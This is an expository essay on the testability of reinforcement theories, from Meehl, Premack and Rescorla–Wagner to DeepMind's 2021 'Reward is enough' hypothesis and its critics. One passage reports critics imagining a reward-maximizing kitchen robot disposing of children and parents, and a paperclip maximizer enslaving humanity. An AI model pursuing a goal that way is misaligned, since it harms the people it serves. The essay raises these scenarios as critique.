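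Meehl's Strong Law of Effect adds that nothing is learned without such a reinforcer. Blodgett's rats seemed to learn a maze without food, which is a problem for this law but not for the weak one. A defender could say that something in the maze was a secondary reinforcer, but on Meehl's terms that is a claim about the rat's past, and it is false if the thing never accompanied a known reinforcer. Meehl compared such explanations to blaming a patient's symptoms on the tuberculosis bacillus. That diagnosis leaves out the details of the process but could still be wrong.

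The law's weak point is its exceptions. Meehl thought it nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box in return for food, because the urge to eat the liver would interfere. Interference is a fair explanation if the experimenter can identify the interfering response, but assuming it whenever a reinforcer fails makes the law untestable again.

### Premack's rule

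Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, proposed that any response will reinforce any other if, and only if, the animal performs the first at a higher rate than the second when both are freely available. Under this rule, reinforcers are not a special class of things. An experimenter can measure the two rates beforehand and predict which activity will reinforce the other.

Premack first tried this with a monkey that, left to itself, pressed a lever about 50 times a session and opened a small door about 100 times. When the monkey had to press the lever to unlock the door, it pressed about 120 times. When it had to open the door to unlock the lever, it opened the door only about 80 times, so the lever did not reinforce door-opening.

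He then gave 33 first-grade children free access to a pinball machine and a dispenser of chocolate pieces. About three-fifths of them played more often than they ate. A few days later, some of these children had to eat a piece of chocolate before each turn at pinball, and they ate on average 25.5 more pieces than before. Those who could play freely ate only 5 more. Among the children who had preferred chocolate, having to play to eat raised the number of pinball plays by 9.4, compared with 2 for the comparison group. Pinball therefore reinforced eating in some children, while eating reinforced pinball in others. The experimenter prompted children who stood waiting at the locked machine or the empty dish, which somewhat weakens the demonstration.

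Premack predicted that an activity would reinforce a less frequent activity but not a more frequent one, which would make Meehl's Weak Law false. He tested this in *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation* (1963) with four monkeys and four devices. When only one device was available at a time, a monkey called Chicko worked a plunger about 78 times an hour, a door 382 times and a horizontal lever 543 times. When Chicko had to work the plunger to get access to the door, plunger use rose to 214. When the horizontal lever was required instead, lever use fell to 424.

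Most of the support for Premack's rule came from one monkey, Chicko. Another monkey had no clear preferences, so the rule predicted little or no reinforcement for it, and it showed none. The remaining two had weak preferences, and several of their more frequent activities failed to reinforce less frequent ones. A strict follower of Meehl could also object that nothing in the experiment increased Chicko's use of the horizontal lever, so Premack had not shown that this behavior could be strengthened.

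### Response deprivation

Premack usually required one instance of an activity for each instance of another. In *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967) changed this ratio and got results that his rule could not explain.

Experimenters gave college students a wheel to turn and a bar to press, and 36 of 39 spent more time on the wheel. The experimenters then locked the wheel, and each bar press released it for ten seconds. Premack's rule predicts that all 36 would press the bar more. Of the 18 who had pressed it least when both were free, 14 pressed more, compared with only 7 of the 18 who had pressed it most. Most students in the latter group had already been pressing often enough to keep the wheel available, so they didn't need to press more.

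In the next experiment, students had to turn the wheel ten times for each press of the bar. Pressing the bar, the less popular activity, was now the reward, so by Premack's rule it should have had no effect. But of the 21 students who preferred the wheel and would have lost bar presses by carrying on as before, 16 turned it more. Their median count of small wheel movements rose from 323 to 695. When the experimenters simply forbade another group to press the bar, wheel-turning fell, so boredom without the bar doesn't explain the increase.

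This led to the response-deprivation account, on which an activity reinforces another when the arrangement would leave the person with less of it than usual unless they did more of the other. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, state the condition as an inequality:

$$\frac{I}{C} > \frac{O_i}{O_c}$$

Here $I$ is the amount of the required activity that earns an amount $C$ of the other one, and $O_i$ and $O_c$ are how much of each the person does when both are freely available.

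Suppose a child with free choice colours for 20 minutes and does arithmetic for 5, a ratio of 4. If ten minutes of colouring earn one minute of arithmetic, the ratio is 10, and the child should colour more to make up some of the lost arithmetic time. If two minutes of colouring earn one of arithmetic, the ratio is 2, and colouring should not increase. These numbers are invented, but Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a classroom study in which children coloured more to gain access to arithmetic problems, even though they spent far more time on colouring than on arithmetic when free to choose. Premack's results are a special case, because with a one-for-one exchange the inequality holds exactly when the rewarding activity is the more frequent one.

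The account would be wrong if the required activity regularly failed to increase under arrangements that satisfied the inequality, or increased just as much under arrangements that did not. The account depends on measuring the free rates first, in the same circumstances. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan note that practitioners often estimate them from casual observation instead. A prediction based on such an estimate can still be tested if the estimate is fixed before the result is known.

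All these accounts assume that a consequence strengthens the response before it. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* (2024) cites an experiment that casts doubt on that assumption. After pigeons earned food in one place, the next food was available in another, and they increasingly switched places after being fed. The food made the response that had just earned it less likely, apparently because it signalled where the next food would be. The law of effect could still hold if "switching" counts as the reinforced response, but the experimenter would have to choose that unit before seeing what the pigeons did.

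### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

Psychologists studied signals more directly in Pavlovian conditioning, where a cue comes before an outcome regardless of what the animal does. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) showed that pairing the two was not enough to create an association, although many psychologists had assumed it was.

Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food. A few times a session, a three-minute cue came on and ended in a brief shock. Rats that expect a shock stop pressing, so to measure the cue's effect, Kamin divided the presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rats stopped pressing completely.

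One group received eight trials in which a light and a noise came on together before the shock. When Kamin then tested the light alone, the median ratio was 0.05. Another group received the same eight trials after sixteen in which the noise alone preceded the shock, and this earlier training *blocked* learning about the light. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 of rats that had never experienced the light with a shock.

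The rats had noticed the light, although Kamin first suspected they had not. Among 153 rats trained on the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 the first time the light accompanied it, before anything had followed the combination. Kamin came to think that animals learn about an outcome only to the extent that it surprises them, and the shock was no surprise after the noise.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972. In simplified form, the change in the strength of a cue $X$ on one trial is

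$$\Delta V_X = \alpha\left(\lambda - \sum V\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate, $\lambda$ is the size of the outcome and $\sum V$ is the total prediction from all the cues present. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024) identifies the summed prediction as the small but critical change from earlier equations, which had calculated a separate error for each cue.

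Suppose food has size 1 and a light already predicts it fully, with strength 1. If a tone is then added to the light, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the tone gains no strength however often food follows. Without the earlier training with the light, both cues start at 0. If they are equally noticeable and the learning rate is 0.2, each gains 0.2 on the first trial. The total prediction is then 0.4 and the error 0.6, so each gains another 0.12 on the next trial, and they eventually settle at 0.5 each. The tone is paired with the same food in both cases, and only the animal's earlier experience with the light differs.

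The rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even when food follows them every time, which sounds absurd in Skinner's vocabulary. Suppose an experimenter trains a light and a tone separately until each has strength 1, then presents them together with the usual food. The total prediction is 2, so the error is −1 and both cues should lose strength. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (2015) reports that Rescorla found this effect, known as overexpectation.

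The rule has also failed some tests. If a tone sounds repeatedly and nothing follows, the outcome and the prediction are both 0, so nothing should change, yet animals later learn about that tone more slowly. Even blocking is in dispute, because Maes and colleagues reported fifteen failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes the failures to their choice of cues, repeated test trials and reliance on a single control procedure. Kamin had said that blocking is only partial when training on the first cue is incomplete, and that it probably requires cues between which learning does not transfer. Experimenters can check both conditions before they test for blocking, so this defence need not be an excuse made after a replication fails.

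### Errors that move through time

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a trial as a single moment. It therefore cannot explain how a cue gains strength by predicting another cue, as the click of Skinner's food dispenser might pass some of its power to a light that came before it. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which updates predictions at every step. Its error is

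$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the total future reward predicted from the situation at step $t$, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that arrives next, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The learner compares its old prediction with the reward just received plus its new prediction, so it can learn without waiting for the final outcome.

In a simple example, a light is followed by a tone and then by food worth 1, with $\gamma = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.5. On the first trial, the only error comes when the food arrives, and it raises the tone's value to 0.5. On the second, the step from light to tone has an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the light's value to 0.25. After many trials, the food causes no error, and the only error comes when the light appears. The same error can also train a policy by making an action more probable when the outcome is better than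 predicted.

Wolfram Schultz had meanwhile been recording from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys' midbrains. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that these neurons behaved much like $\delta$. They fired in response to unexpected juice. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dropped at the moment it had been due. In 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz repeated the blocking design with monkeys and found that a blocked cue produced little or no dopamine response.

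Recordings show only that dopamine activity correlates with prediction errors. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the reward arrived in a blocking experiment. The rats should have learned nothing about the added cue because the reward was already fully predicted, but they did learn about it. This is good evidence that a burst of dopamine can act as a prediction error, though it doesn't prove that natural bursts always encode one.

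Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the account in 2022. They gave mice sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response to each reward grew with experience, which the standard account does not predict. They proposed that dopamine helps animals work backward from a reward to its cause. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues argued from other experiments in mice that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns rather than signaling the prediction error.

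A 2025 study by Lechen Qian and colleagues supported temporal-difference learning. When they added extra rewards between trials without warning, mice responded less to the original cue, in both licking and dopamine. The response to the original cue did not fall when a different cue came before the extra rewards. Jeong's model did not predict this difference, but a temporal-difference model did once the researchers gave it a suitable representation of the time between trials. This matters because a modeller who can choose any representation after seeing the data has some of the freedom that Chomsky objected to in Skinner. The prediction-error account still explains much of the evidence, but it is unsettled whether it describes the whole function of these dopamine signals.

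### How much of the vacuity charge survives

For laboratory learning, these experiments answer Chomsky's charge that reinforcement is untestable. Experiments could refute Meehl's Strong Law, which holds that learning requires reinforcement, and Eisenberger's students did refute Premack's rule. Dopamine recordings may even give researchers a sign of reinforcement that they can observe before checking whether the animal has learned, which Chomsky said was missing.

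These accounts are testable because they require someone to measure the free rates, fix the terms of the exchange or choose the cues before the behaviour occurs. Skinner accepted no such requirement in *Verbal Behavior*. Nobody can meet it for a writer whom readers will supposedly reinforce centuries later, and Skinner did not meet it for the viewer who says "Dutch". Chomsky's charge therefore still holds against most of Skinner's interpretations of conversation, but not against reinforcement as a scientific concept.

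The Rescorla–Wagner rule applies to some human judgements, though none of this work is a theory of grammar. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes an experiment in which people learned to diagnose imaginary patients from their symptoms. One symptom occurred equally often with a rare disease and a common disease, but people who saw it chose the rare disease more often. A simple network trained with an equivalent rule made the same mistake.

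In that network, however, the researchers had already chosen which symptoms to use as inputs. The rule adjusts how much each feature counts but doesn't choose the features. A learner that represents "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "Marking papers can be a nuisance" only by their word endings and function words will treat them alike, however well it corrects its errors. To explain why English speakers distinguish them, a theory must also specify how the learner represents a sentence.

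## The 2021 hypothesis that reward is enough for intelligence

In a 2021 paper, Richard Sutton, who had helped develop temporal-difference learning, and three other researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed that reward could account for far more than lever-pressing. The paper reports no new experiments. It makes one claim about what intelligence is for and another about how engineers could build it.

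### The hypothesis and the conjecture

AI researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, training vision systems to label objects and language systems to parse sentences. Silver and colleagues proposed that a single objective could underlie all of these abilities. They hypothesised that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They reasoned that in a complicated world an agent can't collect much reward unless it can perceive, remember and plan, so behaviour that maximises reward must display those abilities. They thought this explained why an ability exists as well as what it does. For example, a visual system distinguishes crocodiles from logs, and an animal needs this ability to avoid being eaten.

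The hypothesis leaves open whether the agent's behaviour came from evolution, a programmer or learning. Silver and colleagues also conjectured that powerful agents that learn by trial and error to maximize reward will in practice become intelligent if their environment is complex enough. They gave no guarantee about how much experience this would take, which they said would depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the agent's inductive biases (its tendencies to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data).

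The hypothesis could be true and the conjecture false if maximizing reward requires intelligence but no practical learning procedure ever produces it. Sutton made a similar distinction in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. When Hanson asked why the paper didn't explain how agents build models of the world, Sutton answered, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

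Silver and colleagues conceded that a weaker hypothesis would be trivial, because for any behaviour one can choose a reward that the behaviour maximizes. One could, for instance, reward a system each time it produces a grammatical sentence. Skinner did something similar when he picked out the property of a painting that made someone say "Dutch". Silver and colleagues therefore make the stronger claim that abilities arise from maximizing rewards that were not chosen to produce those abilities, such as food or a clean kitchen. This rules out explaining grammar by a reward for grammar, and it gives the hypothesis content that Skinner's account lacked. But the paper says only that these rewards correspond to "pragmatic goals", and gives no test for telling a pragmatic goal from one that somebody has picked to fit the behaviour.

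### Squirrels, pebbles and Go

In the paper's main example, a squirrel's reward is satiation. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel presumably has to recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the locations and mislead other squirrels about them. Silver and colleagues add that rewards based on survival, freedom from pain or number of offspring would require much the same abilities, so it may not matter much which reward an agent has.

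"Reward Is Enough," like much of *Verbal Behavior*, interprets familiar facts. It plausibly explains why memory is useful to a squirrel, but its hypothesis is harder to test because defenders are free to choose which reward an animal is maximizing. For example, a mother who goes hungry while nursing her young is not minimizing hunger, but a defender can reply that her reward was offspring.

The pebble collector is an imaginary agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it picks up. To collect as many as possible, it might need to find beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry stone or found a company. The example is a good argument that sophisticated abilities can be useful even for a silly goal, but it is weaker support for the conjecture, because a learner may never acquire those abilities. The agent can collect pebbles steadily by walking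 up and down one beach, and its first clumsy attempts to persuade a passer-by would bring no reward.

AlphaZero provides evidence for the hypothesis. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, local patterns of stones, tactics and endgames, used a different method for each, and found the methods very hard to combine. AlphaZero, whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost, learned all of these as parts of one way of playing. It also learned to balance territory against influence, which nobody had satisfactorily formalized. In chess, the same algorithm learned about king safety and the mobility of pieces. Silver and colleagues also cite agents that learned Atari video games from the score, and robots that learned to handle objects from a reward for successful grips. These results show that one reward can produce several coordinated abilities that nobody rewarded separately.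 Silver and colleagues acknowledge that these settings are far narrower than the natural world.

### Language and the debt to Skinner

Silver and colleagues acknowledged that systems trained to predict text had made great progress, but they doubted that prediction alone would produce everything people do with language. People use language to achieve goals. A salesperson learns which words sell, two people carrying an awkward object have to fit their words to what they see and feel, and a new disease may require language that no existing text contains. They proposed that language "in its full richness" arises from the pursuit of reward, since understanding a shout of "danger" helps a person avoid harm and negotiating helps them get food.

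These are good reasons for having a language, but they don't explain why a language has the grammar it has. A teacher who complains that "marking papers are a nuisance" will be understood and will probably get as much sympathy as one who says "is". A defender of the hypothesis could answer that listeners penalize such mistakes, but would have to show, as Chomsky demanded of Skinner, that they do so often enough for a learner to pick up the rule.

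"Reward is enough" has one sentence on behaviourism. It traces the idea of language as reward maximization to Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* and distinguishes reinforcement learning as letting the agent "construct and use internal state". Hanson objected to Sutton that the trouble with applying Skinner to language had been identifying the reward. His example was a mother who corrects "we go to the store" to "we went", after which the child goes on saying "go". Sutton replied that he hadn't studied the controversy carefully, but understood it to be about a ban on discussing what is inside the mind, which is what AI researchers study. His reply answers Chomsky's complaint that Skinner ignored internal structure, but not his complaint that Skinner couldn't say what the reinforcer was.

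In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) argued that the hypothesis does not differ from behaviourism even over internal state. He considered it radical behaviourism in newer words, with stimuli renamed states, responses renamed actions, and reinforcement and punishment renamed rewards. He quoted Skinner as writing that an organism behaves as it does because of its current structure, most of which introspection can't reach. So Skinner did not deny that animals have internal states.

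Glukhov is right about Skinner's position, but reinforcement learning differs greatly from it in practice. Skinner would not let a theory of internal states explain behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning researchers build and study such states, including the predictions in temporal-difference learning. Glukhov also ignores the difference between reward and reinforcement in the translation. The comparison fits the hypothesis better than the field, because the hypothesis, like Skinner, explains behaviour by its consequences and leaves open what happens inside the agent.

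### Is the argument circular?

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat thought the paper had repeated Skinner's mistake. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* he called its claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and reduced it to three propositions:

1. Maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that people study as intelligence.
2. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals.
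3. Success is measured by maximizing reward.

Roitblat concluded that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to maximize reward and then use reward maximization to explain intelligence. He compared this to the medical candidate in Molière who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also cited Chomsky's review, arguing that Silver and colleagues assume every ability must have solved some problem, without knowing which problem, just as Skinner assumed that some feature of the painting must have prompted the remark "Dutch".

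*Reward is enough* takes its definition of intelligence as achieving goals from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, and represents goals by rewards. On those terms, a system good at maximizing all sorts of rewards must be generally intelligent. Sutton told Hanson that such a system is intelligent "almost by definition". Roitblat's charge is therefore fair where the paper discusses general intelligence. People are free to adopt a definition if it proves useful, but doing so does not establish any fact about squirrels. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges rival definitions by criteria including exactness and fruitfulness, and prefers one that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the prediction.

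"Reward Is Enough" also makes a claim about abilities, which isn't true by definition. Experimenters can test whether a squirrel remembers where it buried its nuts without first deciding what the squirrel maximizes.

Roitblat's third proposition leaves out the second half of the paper's sentence, the claim that success "demands a variety of abilities associated with intelligence". This is a statement about the world that could be false. Roitblat compares the argument to explaining wealth by the accumulation of money, which is circular because that is what being wealthy means. The paper's claim is more like saying that nobody in a certain town gets rich without learning to read, which is not circular.

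Glukhov questions whether success requires intelligence, pointing out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Silver and colleagues could reply that a plant's environment requires different abilities. They count an agent's body as part of its environment, so an oak and a squirrel in its branches have different environments. This reply is reasonable if someone can say beforehand which environments require which abilities. If the only evidence that an environment requires memory is that the animals in it have good memories, the argument is circular.

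Roitblat also borrowed an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. In St Mark's in Venice, decorated triangular spaces lie between the arches. The spaces are a by-product of the architect's choice of arches, though they look like the purpose of the design. An ability might likewise be a by-product. To show that memory serves to reduce a squirrel's hunger, one would need evidence that squirrels with worse memories go hungrier.

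### What the designer supplies

Roitblat's other main objection was that reward can only select among actions that are already available. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. Pigeons will peck a lit key in a dark box even without reward, so the experimenters who trained them to peck had unknowingly chosen an action that pigeons were ready to perform.

He applied this to AlphaZero, whose designers had written that it learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. They gave it the rules, a network that assigns a probability to each move from a given board position, and a procedure for searching the tree of possible continuations. AlphaZero never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns or that it couldn't stack the stones. Roitblat concluded that its success was largely due to the people who had reduced Go to this form.

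He was right that "blank slate" was an exaggeration. But the rules of Go do not include its opening theory. AlphaZero's designers supplied the individual moves, and the program learned from reward how to combine them into strategies that nobody had supplied, including sequences that strong players had not used.

Roitblat also held that for reward to be enough, it would have to work without such constraints. Silver and colleagues don't claim that it does. They write that a newborn gazelle may have to flee a lion before it has had a chance to learn, so an agent may need innate knowledge, which comes from evolution in animals and from design in machines. They expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer and lives longer. On this reading, "enough" means enough as an objective, given a capable learner with suitable senses and actions. McGill University lecture slides on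 the paper offer a more modest title, "Interaction + Goals are enough".

*Agent-centric learning* (2025) notes that designers also traditionally fix the reward in advance with a task in mind. A designer who chooses a reward because it leads to the desired ability is doing what the 2021 paper concedes is trivial.

### The network that learned the past tense

Roitblat took the idea of hidden help from a 1980s dispute. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland described a small neural network that turned the sounds of a verb's root into the sounds of its past tense. They wanted to show that behaviour can follow a rule that isn't written anywhere in the mechanism, just as a honeycomb is regular although the wax contains no plan of it.

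Children seem to learn the past tense in three overlapping stages. They first use a few common forms correctly, such as "came" and "went". Then they pick up the regular ending and overextend it, saying "comed" or "wented". Finally they use regular and irregular forms side by side. The network went through a similar sequence. On each trial, the training procedure compared the network's output with the correct past tense and adjusted the connections that had contributed to errors. The procedure used no reward, so the result bears on whether a general learning procedure can pick up grammar, but not on whether learning from reward can.

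The network could not take in a word as a string of sounds, so Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples. For example, "cat" became *#ca*, *cat* and *at#*, where # marks the edge of the word. They then coded each triple by features of its sounds, such as whether a sound was a vowel, and acknowledged that the choice of features was important to the model's behaviour. The psychologists Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning* (1988) that such networks had representations based on linguistic rules built into them, which would mean that the network had learned less than it seemed to.

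In *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince criticized it on different grounds in the same year. They listed eight faults, among them that the network could not represent certain words and could learn rules found in no human language. For example, the network could not distinguish the words *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") in Oykangand, an Australian language, because they contain the same triples. They estimated that the network preferred the right past tense for only about 67% of English verbs. Its childlike stages also came from the training schedule, which presented irregular verbs first and then added many regular ones at once, whereas children hear a fairly constant mixture.

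Lachter and Bever objected that the encoding helped the model too much, while Pinker and Prince found that it also hindered the model. Both criticisms show how much depended on a choice the designers made before any learning began.

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tried the task again with a type of network developed for translation. It read each verb and produced its past tense one sound at a time. They gave it no features of sounds, so it had to learn which sounds behave alike. They trained it on about four-fifths of 4,039 verbs and tested it on verbs it had not seen. It got 95.1% of these right (98.9% of the regular verbs and 28.6% of the irregular ones). Most of the irregular verbs it got right, such as "retell", were related to verbs in its training data. Its mistakes on irregular verbs were forms like "throwed", which children also produce,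 and it never produced blends like "ated".

A rule-learning program given features of sounds got 94.5% of the same verbs right, but it treated every verb as regular and so missed all the irregular ones. The network's overall score was close to this, but it also learned the exceptions. This result answers much of Lachter and Bever's criticism of the encoding, although people still chose the task, divided the words into sounds and supplied the correct answers.

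Whether the network resembles a human learner is less clear. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same kind of network twenty times, changing only the random starting values and which of two similar verb lists it learned from. All the networks were nearly perfect on their training verbs. The researchers then compared them with people who had been asked for the past tenses of invented verbs such as "scride". For regular past tenses, the correlation between a network's preferences and people's ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 across runs. Even when the researchers pooled fifty networks as if they were fifty people, the networks matched people less closely than an older rule-based model did. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) goes further and argues that neural networks have persistently failed to reproduce the pattern of children's errors.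 Kirov and Cotterell's network did make one kind of childlike error, but it also turned "thin" into "thun", and children seldom treat a regular verb as irregular.

None of this refutes Pinker and Prince's argument as they understood it. In a reply to a critic, they wrote that they had never claimed such networks could not learn the past tense in principle. They wanted to know which theory of human psychology is true. Prince and Pinker (1988) also argued that defenders of networks can either propose a particular kind of network and test its predictions, or appeal to networks so general that they could implement any rules, in which case the rules are the explanation. This is close to Chomsky's charge against Skinner, and it applies to reward too, because "some agent maximizing some reward" predicts nothing about verbs until someone describes the agent.

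### Can one number carry several goals?

In *Reward is enough*, reward is always a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepted that reward might underlie intelligence but denied that a single number was enough. A driverless car, for example, has to save time and energy and avoid harming people. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of such aims. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighting them rules out some sensible compromises.

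Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has three possible policies. The reckless one scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the timid one 0 and 10, and the balanced one 4 and 4. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on speed, the reward is

$$R = w \cdot \text{speed} + (1-w)\cdot \text{safety}$$

The balanced policy earns 4 for any weights. The reckless one earns $10w$ and the timid one $10(1-w)$. One of these is always at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced policy best, even if every passenger would prefer it. But the weighted sum causes this problem. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, the balanced policy earns 4 and the others earn 0.

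No single number can represent the preferences of someone who puts safety absolutely first and considers speed only to break ties, if safety and speed both vary continuously. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reports a theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a reward of the standard kind can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. These include completeness (the agent can compare any two options) and continuity (no aim is infinitely more important than another). *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this result that one reward cannot encode goals that are incomparable or incommensurable.

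These results concern whether reward can represent every goal. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that this is a different hypothesis from theirs, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one goal that reward can represent. A squirrel could need memory to satisfy its hunger even if no number could represent a person's loyalties. Vamplew and colleagues grant that a single reward is enough for learning and imitation, and for agents to develop a language. They doubt that it is enough for subtler uses of language, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. But an agent with one long-term reward could also have reason to protect that trust, because it will need the person's help again.

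Vamplew and colleagues are more convincing about changing goals. An agent that has seen only its total reward can't tell how much came from speed and how much from safety, so it has little information for adapting if its priorities change. An agent that keeps separate scores can prepare policies for different priorities in advance. They also argue that animals work this way. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait, and the value the brain places on food or water depends on what the animal currently lacks.

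Sutton answered Hanson that what look like several goals are ways of getting one reward. A person who wants a fancy car and a nice home but can't afford both chooses between them. People are good at making such trade-offs, so Sutton saw no need for more than one number, and said he would keep that as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could. But choosing between two things does not show that people are comparing amounts of a single thing. Sutton also said that "we don't know what our rewards are", and until somebody proposes what they are, no human choice can count against his view.

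Several critics also objected that a single reward is dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagined a kitchen robot whose reward for cleanliness would teach it to recognize utensils and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replied that it might get rid of the utensils, the children and their parents. Vamplew and colleagues likened the pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence that enslaves humanity and uses up every resource to make paperclips. They rightly complained that the paper calls for building general intelligence without discussing safety. But the objection tends to support the hypothesis, because a robot that could outwit a household to keep its kitchen clean would be highly intelligent.

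### What would count against each claim

Glukhov offered crime as a counterexample, since many criminals could earn more from honest work. This refutes the idea that criminals maximize income, but not the hypothesis, which does not say that income is the reward. A test of the hypothesis must specify the reward and the environment first and define the ability separately. The clearest evidence against it would be an agent that collected nearly the maximum reward in a rich environment without the abilities that the environment supposedly demands. A pebble collector might do this by perfecting one machine for rounding stones and never learning anything about tides or people. One such agent would refute the claim about pebbles, and similar results with many simple rewards would undermine the paper's view that intelligence is much the same whatever the reward.

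An animal ability that serves none of the proposed rewards would also count against the hypothesis. Researchers could test for this by impairing an ability and checking whether the animal then obtains less of those rewards. A defender could respond by proposing another reward, as Skinner did, but the hypothesis would then lose its intended content.

An agent that learned badly and collected little reward would be evidence only against the conjecture, since the hypothesis does not cover whether learning succeeds. A single failure would be weak evidence, because the conjecture applies to "powerful" agents in "complex" environments and sets no limit on experience. According to the McGill slides, most environments used in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough, so a supporter of the conjecture can blame the environment. Researchers could prevent this by agreeing beforehand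 on which environments count as rich, how much experience an agent gets and which abilities it should gain. If the best available agents then gained only narrow skills from that much experience in each of many such environments, the results would count strongly against the conjecture.

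## When "it maximizes reward" can be false

For any behaviour there is some reward it maximizes, as Silver and colleagues conceded. The one-line proof helps identify what a theorist has to rule out before evidence can count against the claim that an agent maximizes reward.

### A reward for every policy

Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that gives one action after each possible history $h$ of what has happened so far. Now define the reward for action $a$ as

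$$r(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Over $T$ steps the policy earns $T$, the most that any policy could earn, and a policy that ever acts differently earns less.

The thermostat policy "on below 70" beat "always on" when the reward was for a comfortable room. If the reward is instead 1 for every step with the heater on, "always on" earns 10 over ten steps and "on below 70" earns 7. Even a thermostat with its switch jammed on therefore maximizes some reward.

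*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses a similar construction, with +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other, to show that a reward can specify any deterministic policy that needs no memory. This is useful to an engineer who already knows which policy she wants, but it doesn't explain an observed agent's behavior, because we have to know what the agent does before we can write down the reward.

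An even simpler reward function is zero everywhere. Every policy then receives zero reward, so every policy is optimal. This was a practical problem for Ng and Russell (2000), who wanted to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the same policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes their remedy, which was to prefer small rewards that are zero in most states and make the observed action much better than the next best. This excludes the zero reward, but it only selects among rewards that fit the policy and gives no evidence that the selected one is the agent's own.

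### Two states and one rule

Theorists usually assume a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. A small example shows how much this restriction rules out.

A machine alternates between a red state and a green state whatever the agent does. In each state the agent presses left (L) or right (R), and its task is to press the same button in both. A policy that depends only on the state can be written as two letters, the button pressed in red followed by the button pressed in green. Of the four such policies (LL, RR, LR and RL), only LL and RR are acceptable.

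Let the machine start in red, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. An agent that presses $x$ in red and $y$ in green earns

$$V(xy)=r(\text{red},x)+\gamma\, r(\text{green},y)+\gamma^2 r(\text{red},x)+\dots=\frac{r(\text{red},x)+\gamma\, r(\text{green},y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This value is a sum $f(x)+g(y)$, where $f$ depends only on the red button and $g$ only on the green one. It follows that

$$V(LL)+V(RR)=f(L)+g(L)+f(R)+g(R)=V(LR)+V(RL)$$

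The two acceptable policies, LL and RR, together earn as much as the two unacceptable ones, LR and RL. If LL and RR each earned more than both LR and RL, their total would be larger. So no Markov reward can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

One attempt is to give a reward of 1 for pressing left in either state. Ignoring the discount, LL then earns 2 per round, LR and RL earn 1, and RR earns 0. RR must earn more, but any reward for pressing right in red also goes to RL, and any reward for pressing right in green also goes to LR.

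The claim that a Markov reward picks out the rule "same button in both states" is therefore false. A Markov reward can still account for any single deterministic policy that looks only at the current state. For example, a reward for pressing left accounts for an agent that always presses left.

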